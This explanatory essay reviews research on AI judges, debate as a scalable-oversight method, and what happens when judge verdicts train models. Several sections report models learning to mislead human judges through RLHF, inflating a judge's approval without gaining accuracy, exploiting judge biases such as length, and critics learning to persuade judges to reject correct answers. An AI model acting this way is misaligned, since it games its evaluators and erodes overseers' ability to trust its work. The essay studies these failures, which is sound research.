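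The human result is also less settled than the comparison suggests. Only 31 judges took part, so the 45-point gap is uncertain by about 30 points in either direction. Spamann and colleagues' *Judges in the Lab* (2021) tested 299 judges in seven countries on a similar appeal, and the effect of precedent was again barely detectable and probably smaller than that of irrelevant traits. But Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022) found no effect of sympathy when 61 federal judges decided a car accident case. Sympathy may influence human judges much more in a war crimes appeal than in a car accident case.

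A model could pass Posner and Saran's test by resisting sympathy and still favour the better advocate, as Suttle and Lillis's judges did. The sympathetic version changed facts about the defendant that a model can easily recognise as irrelevant, whereas a well-organised argument about the precedent contains nothing that a formalist would know to ignore.

Sympathy influences later models in some settings. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. Prestige influenced them less than it influences people, but they showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect than people do, which is the tendency to think better of someone because they have been wronged.

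Emotional appeals can also backfire. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, 20 models played jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views. Adding a statement from the defendant did not change the severity of the verdict in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model, but it made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models. Claude Opus 4.6 became harsher in 14% of decisions and milder in 8%, while Gemini 3 Flash became milder in 15% and harsher in 5%. In the paper's example, a woman accused of stabbing her partner describes her fear but also says that she reacted when he came at her, so the jurors may have punished the admission rather than the emotion.

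### The same question twenty times

Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, for settling a child custody case by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) use the case in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* to introduce a similar problem with models. They asked three models of the time 500 questions from split US appeals, asking each one 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero.

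Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These figures overstate how often two runs would disagree, because a question counted even if only one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. If every unstable question had split 10–10, the worst case, two runs would have disagreed on about 6%, 23% and 27% of questions respectively. The models are old, but the consistency figures from Suttle and Lillis suggest that the problem persisted in the models of late 2025.

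Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why the answers vary at temperature zero. One possibility is that rounding varies slightly with the order in which a computer adds numbers, and a busy service may change that order between requests. A tiny difference could change one word of the reasoning, and the rest of the answer would follow from that word.

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. A losing party therefore could not tell from the reasons that another run might have gone the other way. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that in a close case he would want "a human to flip the coin".

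The same report describes a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, a more rule-bound question. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Models may therefore be unstable mainly where the law leaves room for judgment. Those are the close cases, in which a better advocate has the most influence.

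Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also compared the models' answers with the real outcomes. GPT-4o's answers matched the court's decision 54% of the time, Claude 3.5's 53% and Gemini 1.5's 46%, while the models' answers matched each other 70% to 79% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest, as one explanation, that the summaries, which o1 wrote, lean towards one side. Suttle and Lillis used the same kind of summaries, so a judge model's apparent leaning in a case may partly come from o1's summary.

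### Courts and arbitration in late 2026

More than 60% of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). That figure includes any tool used for any task, and looking up a case is very different from asking a model who should win. Judges who have discussed their own use mostly describe it as limited. For example, a federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, but the answer didn't decide the case.

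Parties often can't find out how a judge has used AI. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, report that California judges are testing an AI assistant and that people won't know whether it is reviewing their case. Parties also can't easily sue over a judge's use of AI. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reports a ruling that judicial immunity covers a judge accused of relying entirely on AI for an order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) covers an appeals court's response to a judge who had told a newspaper about using AI on a case. The court quotes a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

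Arbitration has gone further. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties must opt in, according to the lawyer Dominic Sinnott. The system reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award, which a person then reviews (Gorer, *AI Arbitration*, 2026). Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (February 2026) reported that the association still used the system only for these disputes.

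As in the experiment by Suttle and Lillis, the system works only from written material. A large contractor with a specialist lawyer might face a subcontractor who writes the submission alone. At a hearing, an arbitrator might notice a gap in the subcontractor's account and ask about it, but in a documents-only case someone has to spot the gap by reading the submissions.

The effect would probably be smaller in construction disputes than in the experiment. Many of these disputes have a right answer, unlike the split appeals, and the evidence includes contracts, invoices and photographs that neither side created for the case. The Philadelphia murder cases suggest that skilled lawyers also help their clients before human judges, so a model judge could be swayed by advocacy and still be no worse than the person it replaces. Nobody has yet tested this comparison by putting Suttle and Lillis's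 arguments before experienced judges.

Judge models could also change who has the advantage. The stronger and weaker advocates in the experiment were language models, and a subcontractor with a good model might write nearly as well as the contractor's lawyer. But GPT-5.1 often beat GPT-4o easily, so a party using an outdated model could be at a disadvantage without knowing it. A company with many disputes could also test different submissions on a model similar to the judge before filing, while someone with a single case would have less reason to learn how.

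Human review would help most if the reviewer went back to the original submissions, because a draft award that has adopted the better advocate's account will usually read well, and that can hide its faults. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears procurement disputes. The examiners remarked that GPT-4.1's written ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully" and gave it 37 points out of 100.

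An arbitration body could check each case for the influence of advocacy before anyone signs the award. It could have a strong model rewrite the weaker submission from the same documents, then rerun the case several times with each version. If the result differed between the two versions more often than between identical runs, a reviewer would know that the outcome depended on the advocacy. The reviewer could then compare the versions and, if the new one made a point the party had missed, ask both sides about it.

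## Whether debate leads a model judge to the truth

In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, language models argued real appeals, and the stronger advocate usually won, whichever side it was randomly assigned. Some AI safety researchers still hope that argument between models can bring out the truth. They work on scalable oversight, the problem of how people, or models that people trust, can supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as one method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

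### The argument for debate

In the simplest version of debate, two models each answer a question, then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks one model as the winner. Developers would use the verdicts to train the models. The debates could stop after training, because a model that has learned to win them should already give answers it can defend.

The argument that this leads to honest answers has several premises:

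- The judge can't work out the right answer alone, but can settle a narrow point once someone raises it.
- The debaters are about equally able, so each can spot the flaws in what the other says.
- Each debater gains only by winning, so neither has a reason to let the other's errors pass.
- A false claim is harder to defend before this judge than a true one.
- Training brings the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.

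If all these premises hold, a debater does best by telling the truth, even if it has no other reason to be honest. Irving and colleagues call the premise about false claims the central one and state it as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

This is also the premise that eloquence could undermine, because it depends on the judge. Suppose the landlord in the deposit dispute claims that the carpet stain is not on the signed list, and the tenant points to the line where it appears. The landlord loses if the judge reads that line, however well he writes, but he may win if the judge only compares how convincing the two sound. An honest tenant also has to argue from what happened, while a dishonest landlord can pick whichever story is easiest to believe, so the landlord may be more persuasive even if the two are equally skilled.

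*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent trained by debate won't sabotage its work. The argument needs four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the agent will stay about as honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The second claim depends on debate leading the judge to the truth. If the judge rewards eloquence instead, an agent could be very good at debate without being honest.

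### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater might also win with an obfuscated argument, in which a false conclusion rests on many steps and neither debater can find the faulty one in the time available. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument fails. If there are 100 steps and each looks 99% likely to be right, any single step the judge examines will probably be sound.

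Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy in 2025. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability without having to find the flaw. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate moves to that claim. In the example, the estimator can give every step 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. But at 99.9% per step, that chance would be about 90%. The method's guarantee therefore requires arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences in the estimates.

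The same three researchers had addressed a related problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The original argument assumed an honest debater who could carry out an exponential number of computing steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. In their protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can take exponentially many. Proofs like these still assume that the judge answers the remaining small questions correctly, and only experiments can show whether real judges do.

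### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first clear success came from debates between people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued and judged questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge short extracts that the software verified.

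The comparison was consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy is structured like much ordinary use of AI, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of each mistake. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. They attributed only 8% of the mistakes in each format, about two cases each, to rhetoric and style. The true share could be higher, because a judge may be swayed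 by style without showing it. Still, missing evidence seems to have caused many more mistakes than eloquence did.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right no more often in debates (78%) than in consultancies (80%). GPT-4 often repeated extracts it had already shown, and it was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies where it did so, compared with 74% where it argued for the right answer, perhaps because they noticed its clumsy falsehoods.

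Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that drafted each argument 16 times, and another copy chose the draft most likely to persuade. The judges again had not read the stories. The table shows how often they were right.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
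|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| **People** | 60% | 78% | 88% |

### How persuasive debaters can make a judge more accurate

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters and consultants were by changing the model and the number of drafts. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This seems odd if persuasion makes people believe things regardless of whether they are true.

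The explanation is that skill can help one side more than the other. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two ratings, like those of chess players, one for arguing correct answers (*C*) and one for arguing incorrect answers (*I*). When a model debates a copy of itself, the predicted chance that the correct side wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400)).

Suppose a weak debater has a rating of 20 when arguing for correct answers and −20 when arguing for incorrect ones. The correct side then wins 56% of the time. A stronger debater might have ratings of 250 and 100. It is much better than the weak debater at defending falsehoods, but its lead is even larger at defending the truth, so the correct side now wins 70% of the time. These ratings are invented, but in the experiment, too, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew with a debater's overall rating.

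A consultant has no opponent, so the calculation is different. Let *r* be the chance that the judge accepts a right answer from the consultant, and *w* the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. Since the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is ½ + (*r* − *w*)/2. If more skill raises *r* from 85% to 90% and *w* from 50% to 70%, accuracy falls from 67.5% to 60%. Khan and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell as skill rose because models already argue well for correct answers and have more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

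Skill may help the debater arguing for the correct answer more because the story contains more passages that support that answer, and a skilled debater finds them. When people misjudged these debates, it was most often because the correct side argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. "Persuasiveness" in this experiment therefore includes reading and selecting evidence as well as writing. The result doesn't show that better prose favours the truth, since it might help both sides equally if the quotations stayed the same.

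The pattern may not hold elsewhere, either. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) rated five debaters on a wider range of questions. All five did better when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Training could also change the pattern, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that learning to convince a judge of the truth is considerably harder for debaters than learning to exploit its blind spots.

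### When nothing is hidden from the judge

A judge who hasn't read the story can learn a lot from debaters who quote it. Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. Their nine sets of questions covered mathematics, logic, science and images, as well as texts that only the debaters could read. Most of the debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

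Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right only 50% of the time, and might do better by ignoring the consultant. A harder test is whether the judge does better with a debate than when answering alone.

By that test, debate helped most judges when the text was hidden, though letting them read the text helped even more. When nothing was hidden, the gain was small or absent. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. This suggests that much of the gain in the earlier experiments came from debaters supplying missing evidence.

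Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to real use. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. An opponent therefore helps catch a capable model's mistakes, even where it doesn't raise overall accuracy.

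### Judges who start with the wrong belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter as well as surgical ones. Half of the participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite sources. The participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

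The benefit of an opposing debater is clearest among people who started with the correct answer. When a lone consultant argued against that answer, 51% abandoned it. In debates, where a second model opposed the one arguing for the wrong answer, only 12% to 20% switched, depending on how confident they had been.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied less familiar subjects, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

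The rise is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The number of correct answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, and with so few judges, chance alone could produce the final figure. The debates clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but it is less clear that they led people to the truth. The consultancy group also started near 50%, so it had fewer wrong answers to correct.

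Model judges mostly did not gain. The table shows how often six of them were right when they started with their own beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew most of the facts from training, so the debates added little. That explains why accuracy didn't rise much, but not why Gemma's fell by 25 points. Gemma could already answer most of the questions, but the debater arguing for the wrong answer persuaded it to abandon many of its correct ones.

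The researchers also instructed the judge models to adopt a belief, which was false half the time. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, but had little effect on the other three large models. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told each judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if given strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned belief may just have been following the first instruction.

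### Checking a claim and summarising it

The best clue to why debate helps some model judges and not others comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In its version of debate, a model called the proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker judge reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is right. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and nobody criticises it.

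Elasky and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for identifying right solutions and for identifying wrong ones. Accuracy can make a judge that approves everything look better than it is. If 60% of the solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%. The table shows how much the critic improved the macro-F1 and how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge checked the solution for itself.

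| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5** | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by 3 Flash** | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| **Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B** | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| **gpt-oss-120b, judged by gpt-oss-20b** | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
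| **Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B** | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. In the three successful pairings, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions but rejected correct ones about as often as before, so they had not simply become harsher.

In these pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statement as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. It tended instead to summarise the critic's objection and treat it as evidence.

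Suppose the critic says that a program fails when its input is an empty list. A judge that works through the program with an empty list will find out whether this is true, and neither party's style can change the result. Another judge might just note that the proposer calls the program correct and the critic calls it faulty, then decide which sounds more credible. Because that judge has tested neither claim, it has little to go on besides how confident and polished each party sounds.

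This explanation fits the evidence but isn't established. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The judges in the successful pairings also scored within three points of the critic, as they would have if they had just copied a good critic. And no critic had to lie, because each could agree with the proposer whenever it liked, so the experiment shows how a judge can use an honest critic but not how it would cope with a dishonest debater.

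The same limit applies to the finding that further rounds of argument added nothing. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique is an efficient way to check an answer when the critic is trying to be helpful. If the critic might invent a flaw, the proposer's reply could matter much more.

Telling a judge to think harder may not be enough, because the judge must also be able to check the arguments well. When Kenton and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, accuracy tended to fall or stay the same. The researchers suspect that the weaker judges relied on their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

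### A plain truth against a persuasive falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tried to test truth directly against rhetoric. One copy of a model explained the correct answer to a question in a neutral tone, a second argued for a common misconception as forcefully as it could, with no sign of doubt, and a third picked the winner. One question asked which historic Spanish club with a white and black kit helped to found La Liga and has a name beginning with "Real". The persuasive debater argued for "the legendary club, Real Madrid!!", but the right answer is Real Union.

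The judge sometimes chose the persuasive falsehood, and it was often confident when it did. To account for that confidence, Agarwal and Khanna weight each verdict by it. If a judge is wrong in 3 of 10 debates, its ordinary error rate is 30%. If its confidence is 0.9 in each wrong verdict and 0.6 in each right one, its weighted error rate is 2.7 / (2.7 + 4.2), or 39%.

The experiment shows that these judges could be misled, but it doesn't establish that style was the cause. The false answer was always the persuasive one, so we can't tell whether the judges preferred the style or already believed the misconception. Even a plainly worded "Real Madrid" might have won. All five models were also fairly small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the truthful debater had no chance to reply.

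*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models debate better when they argue for what they believe. The researchers define lying as arguing for something the speaker believes is false, so they first asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They kept the 145 questions on which the models gave consistent answers, then had the models argue both sides. All four won more often when they defended their own view.

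GPT-5 then compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them or what the writer believed. It rated the arguments models made against their own views as clearer and more relevant, and these arguments tended to cite more evidence, so the arguments that won debates were not the ones that did better in this comparison.

Carro and colleagues take the debate results as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. Another explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' opinions. Models have similar training, and judge models tend to favour claims they already agree with. The judge gave the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating and whichever side they took. If shared opinion explains the result, the judge resisted the clearer argument only because it already favoured one answer. A debater who told the truth about something the judge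 disbelieved would have had the same difficulty persuading it.

The judge also strongly favoured whoever spoke second when one debater could read the other's latest argument before replying. This is easy to avoid by having both debaters write at the same time, as in most of the other experiments.

### What quotation checks add

In the hidden-story experiments, Khan and colleagues had debaters put quotations between markers. A simple program searched the story for the exact words and labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified ones. Without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates in which the debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

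When a program checks quotations, part of the testimony becomes evidence, because the judge no longer has to decide whether a debater is honest about the words. The program catches invented quotations, but it can't show whether an accurate one is fair. The opponent can supply what a selective quotation leaves out. If a lease states that the tenant must pay for damage "except ordinary wear", the landlord can quote the clause without the exception. The tenant can then quote the exception, and the program will verify that as well.

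In consultancy, the judge has the check but no opposing debater. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants gave the judge more certified text per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters against 362), but dishonest consultants still deceived the judge 40% of the time.

A judge can check code by running it and arithmetic with a calculator, but nobody can look up whether a few nail holes count as ordinary wear. In many disputes between people, the judge can only check one party's account against the other's.

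Looking things up doesn't always help, either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then asked them to research the questions online. The freelancers' searches made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Some also received GPT-4's advice on what to investigate, but it gave them no overall advantage. People who expect a claim to be true may look for support and stop when they find some. To be useful, a check must be one the claim could fail, such as running a program on an empty list to see whether it works.

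In a preliminary experiment with 192 other people, Recchia and colleagues let participants question GPT-3.5 before answering. Participants were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read one short argument for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. Reading the arguments, with no replies and nothing to verify them against, gave participants no clear advantage over accepting the model's answer.

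### Panels of judges

Courts use several jurors partly so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the case. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, a panel of any size is right 60% of the time.

When Carro and colleagues (2026) combined people's individual answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

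Panels of models did not gain significantly from voting, and seven judges did no better than three. But the design made it hard for voting to help. Every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers had instructed most of the panel to hold a false belief in half the trials. If the judges kept to their instructions, a vote could only reproduce the majority's belief. The experiment therefore tests whether a panel can overcome an error that most of its members share, which is a danger when they are copies of one model, but not whether it can cancel out independent mistakes.

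When the copies had to agree, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority gave way to the majority 54% of the time. Even without that requirement, minority judges in panels of three changed their answers three times as often as majority judges. Minority judges who were right gave way more often (26%) than those who were wrong (18%).

Mixed panels did better: with seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges who were wrong now changed their answers more often than those who were right. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds to play, so the gain can't be attributed to the mixture of models alone. They did not try voting with mixed panels. That is the obvious next experiment, because voting avoids the pressure to conform and different models are less likely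 to be misled by the same argument.

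## What happens when a judge's verdicts are used to train and rank models

When developers use a judge model's verdicts to choose between answers or to train a model, a consistent mistake in those verdicts also shapes later answers. A preference for eloquence that hardly shows in single verdicts can become obvious this way.

### Choosing the best of a hundred answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and a judge keeps the one it scores highest. Let each score be *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is the answer's quality and *E* is what its eloquence adds. Assume *Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and that their standard deviations are 1 and *σ*ₑ, respectively.

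The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *σ*ₑ²), so the winning score averages 2.51 × √(1 + *σ*ₑ²). On average, only a share 1/(1 + *σ*ₑ²) of any score is due to quality. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected quality:

2.51 / √(1 + *σ*ₑ²).

The table shows the result for four judges. The last two columns are in standard deviations above the average answer.

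| Spread of eloquence (*σ*ₑ) | Judge picks the better of two answers | Quality of the best of 100 | Eloquence of the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | 2.51 | 0 |
| **0.5** | 85% | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| **1** | 75% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| **3** | 60% | 0.79 | 2.38 |

The judge in the second row picks the better of two answers 85% of the time and loses only a tenth of the possible gain in quality. But when it chooses from 100 answers, its winner is more eloquent than about 87% of them. If it chose from only two, the winner's eloquence would average just 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. The judge is equally biased in both cases, but choosing from more answers makes the bias more visible.

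In a single round, random error in a judge's scores would reduce quality as much as a bias toward eloquence. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Averaging several scores from the same judge reduces the noise but not the bias, because the judge favours the same eloquent answers every time.

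The assumption of independence matters most. If quality and eloquence have a correlation of *r*, the winner's expected quality becomes

2.51 × (1 + *rσ*ₑ) / √(1 + *σ*ₑ² + 2*rσ*ₑ).

With *σ*ₑ = 3 and *r* = 0.5, the gain is 1.74 instead of 0.79, because eloquence is then evidence of quality. With *r* = −0.5, the gain is −0.47, so the answer the judge picks is worse on average than one picked at random. *r* could be negative if answers that ignore awkward facts are easier to write well.

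Assuming a normal distribution also rules out the occasional answer that appeals to the judge far more than any real difference in quality could explain. The calculation covers only selection among answers the model would have written anyway, whereas training can make the model produce answers that were very unlikely at first.

### Training on a judge's approval

Reward hacking is when a model learns to get high scores without doing the task better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for it with human judges. After training on human feedback, models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The judges had a few minutes to check each answer, and they approved wrong answers more often after this training, by about 24 percentage points in reading comprehension and 18 in programming.

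Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern with a model judge. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on the ones it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the real solutions, accuracy rose by three points and approval did not inflate, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

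The accuracy was so low because Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning before it answered. If *a* is accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects, the gap between approval and accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, 1 − *a*. When the model could reason, it was initially right 84% of the time, and the gap was only 9 percentage points. Reward hacking of this kind is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model usually fails.

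Eloquence in the narrow sense probably explains little of Zhou's result. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out and shorter than those it had accepted before, but their arithmetic was wrong. In the selection calculation, *E* should therefore stand for anything the judge likes apart from quality, including a plausible mistake. Style still matters in other settings. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They say this is partly because a single score captures length more easily than conciseness.

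*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how training can also turn a judge's slight preference into a rule in the model trained on its verdicts. For instance, if several judges slightly disfavor some kind of answer, the trained model may refuse to give it.

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer had not worked, apparently because it let the answer it was judging guide the calculation. The contrast between the two instructions resembles the difference between judges who check a critic's claim and judges who only summarise it. The remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be compared exactly, so it suits arithmetic better than a dispute over nail holes.

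### Training with an opponent

Debate might limit reward hacking by rewarding another model for exposing errors that the judge would miss. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave early evidence that training debaters can help a judge. Its debaters answered questions about stories and were assigned their sides in advance. Two studies from 2026 instead let the first debater choose its own answer, and measured whether its answers improved.

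In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote solutions and was rewarded when the judge approved them. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution. They trained a third version on the correct answers to show what a perfect judge could achieve.

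Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the ordinary version, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the perfect judge. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary version and the perfect judge, but the gain was only about two percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of this difference because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

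The results after the peak matter more, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall. They need a method that stays accurate even if they run it for too long. In the ordinary version, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

The critic had a word limit. In early trials without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that debaters trained this way will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Their limits of 50 to 150 words worked, but kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors.

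They also found a reason models pick up a judge's biases so easily. Training on only a fifth of the problems reduced the model's success on new problems much more when it learned from correct answers than when it learned from the judge. A judge may have the same weakness on every problem, whereas each problem can need different mathematics, so a model could learn to please the judge from fairly few examples.

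Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, with a much weaker Llama model as the judge. The proposer became more accurate, finishing between a model trained without a critic and one trained on correct answers. But the judge became much less accurate during the longer debates, mainly because the critic learned to persuade it to reject correct solutions. The same happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

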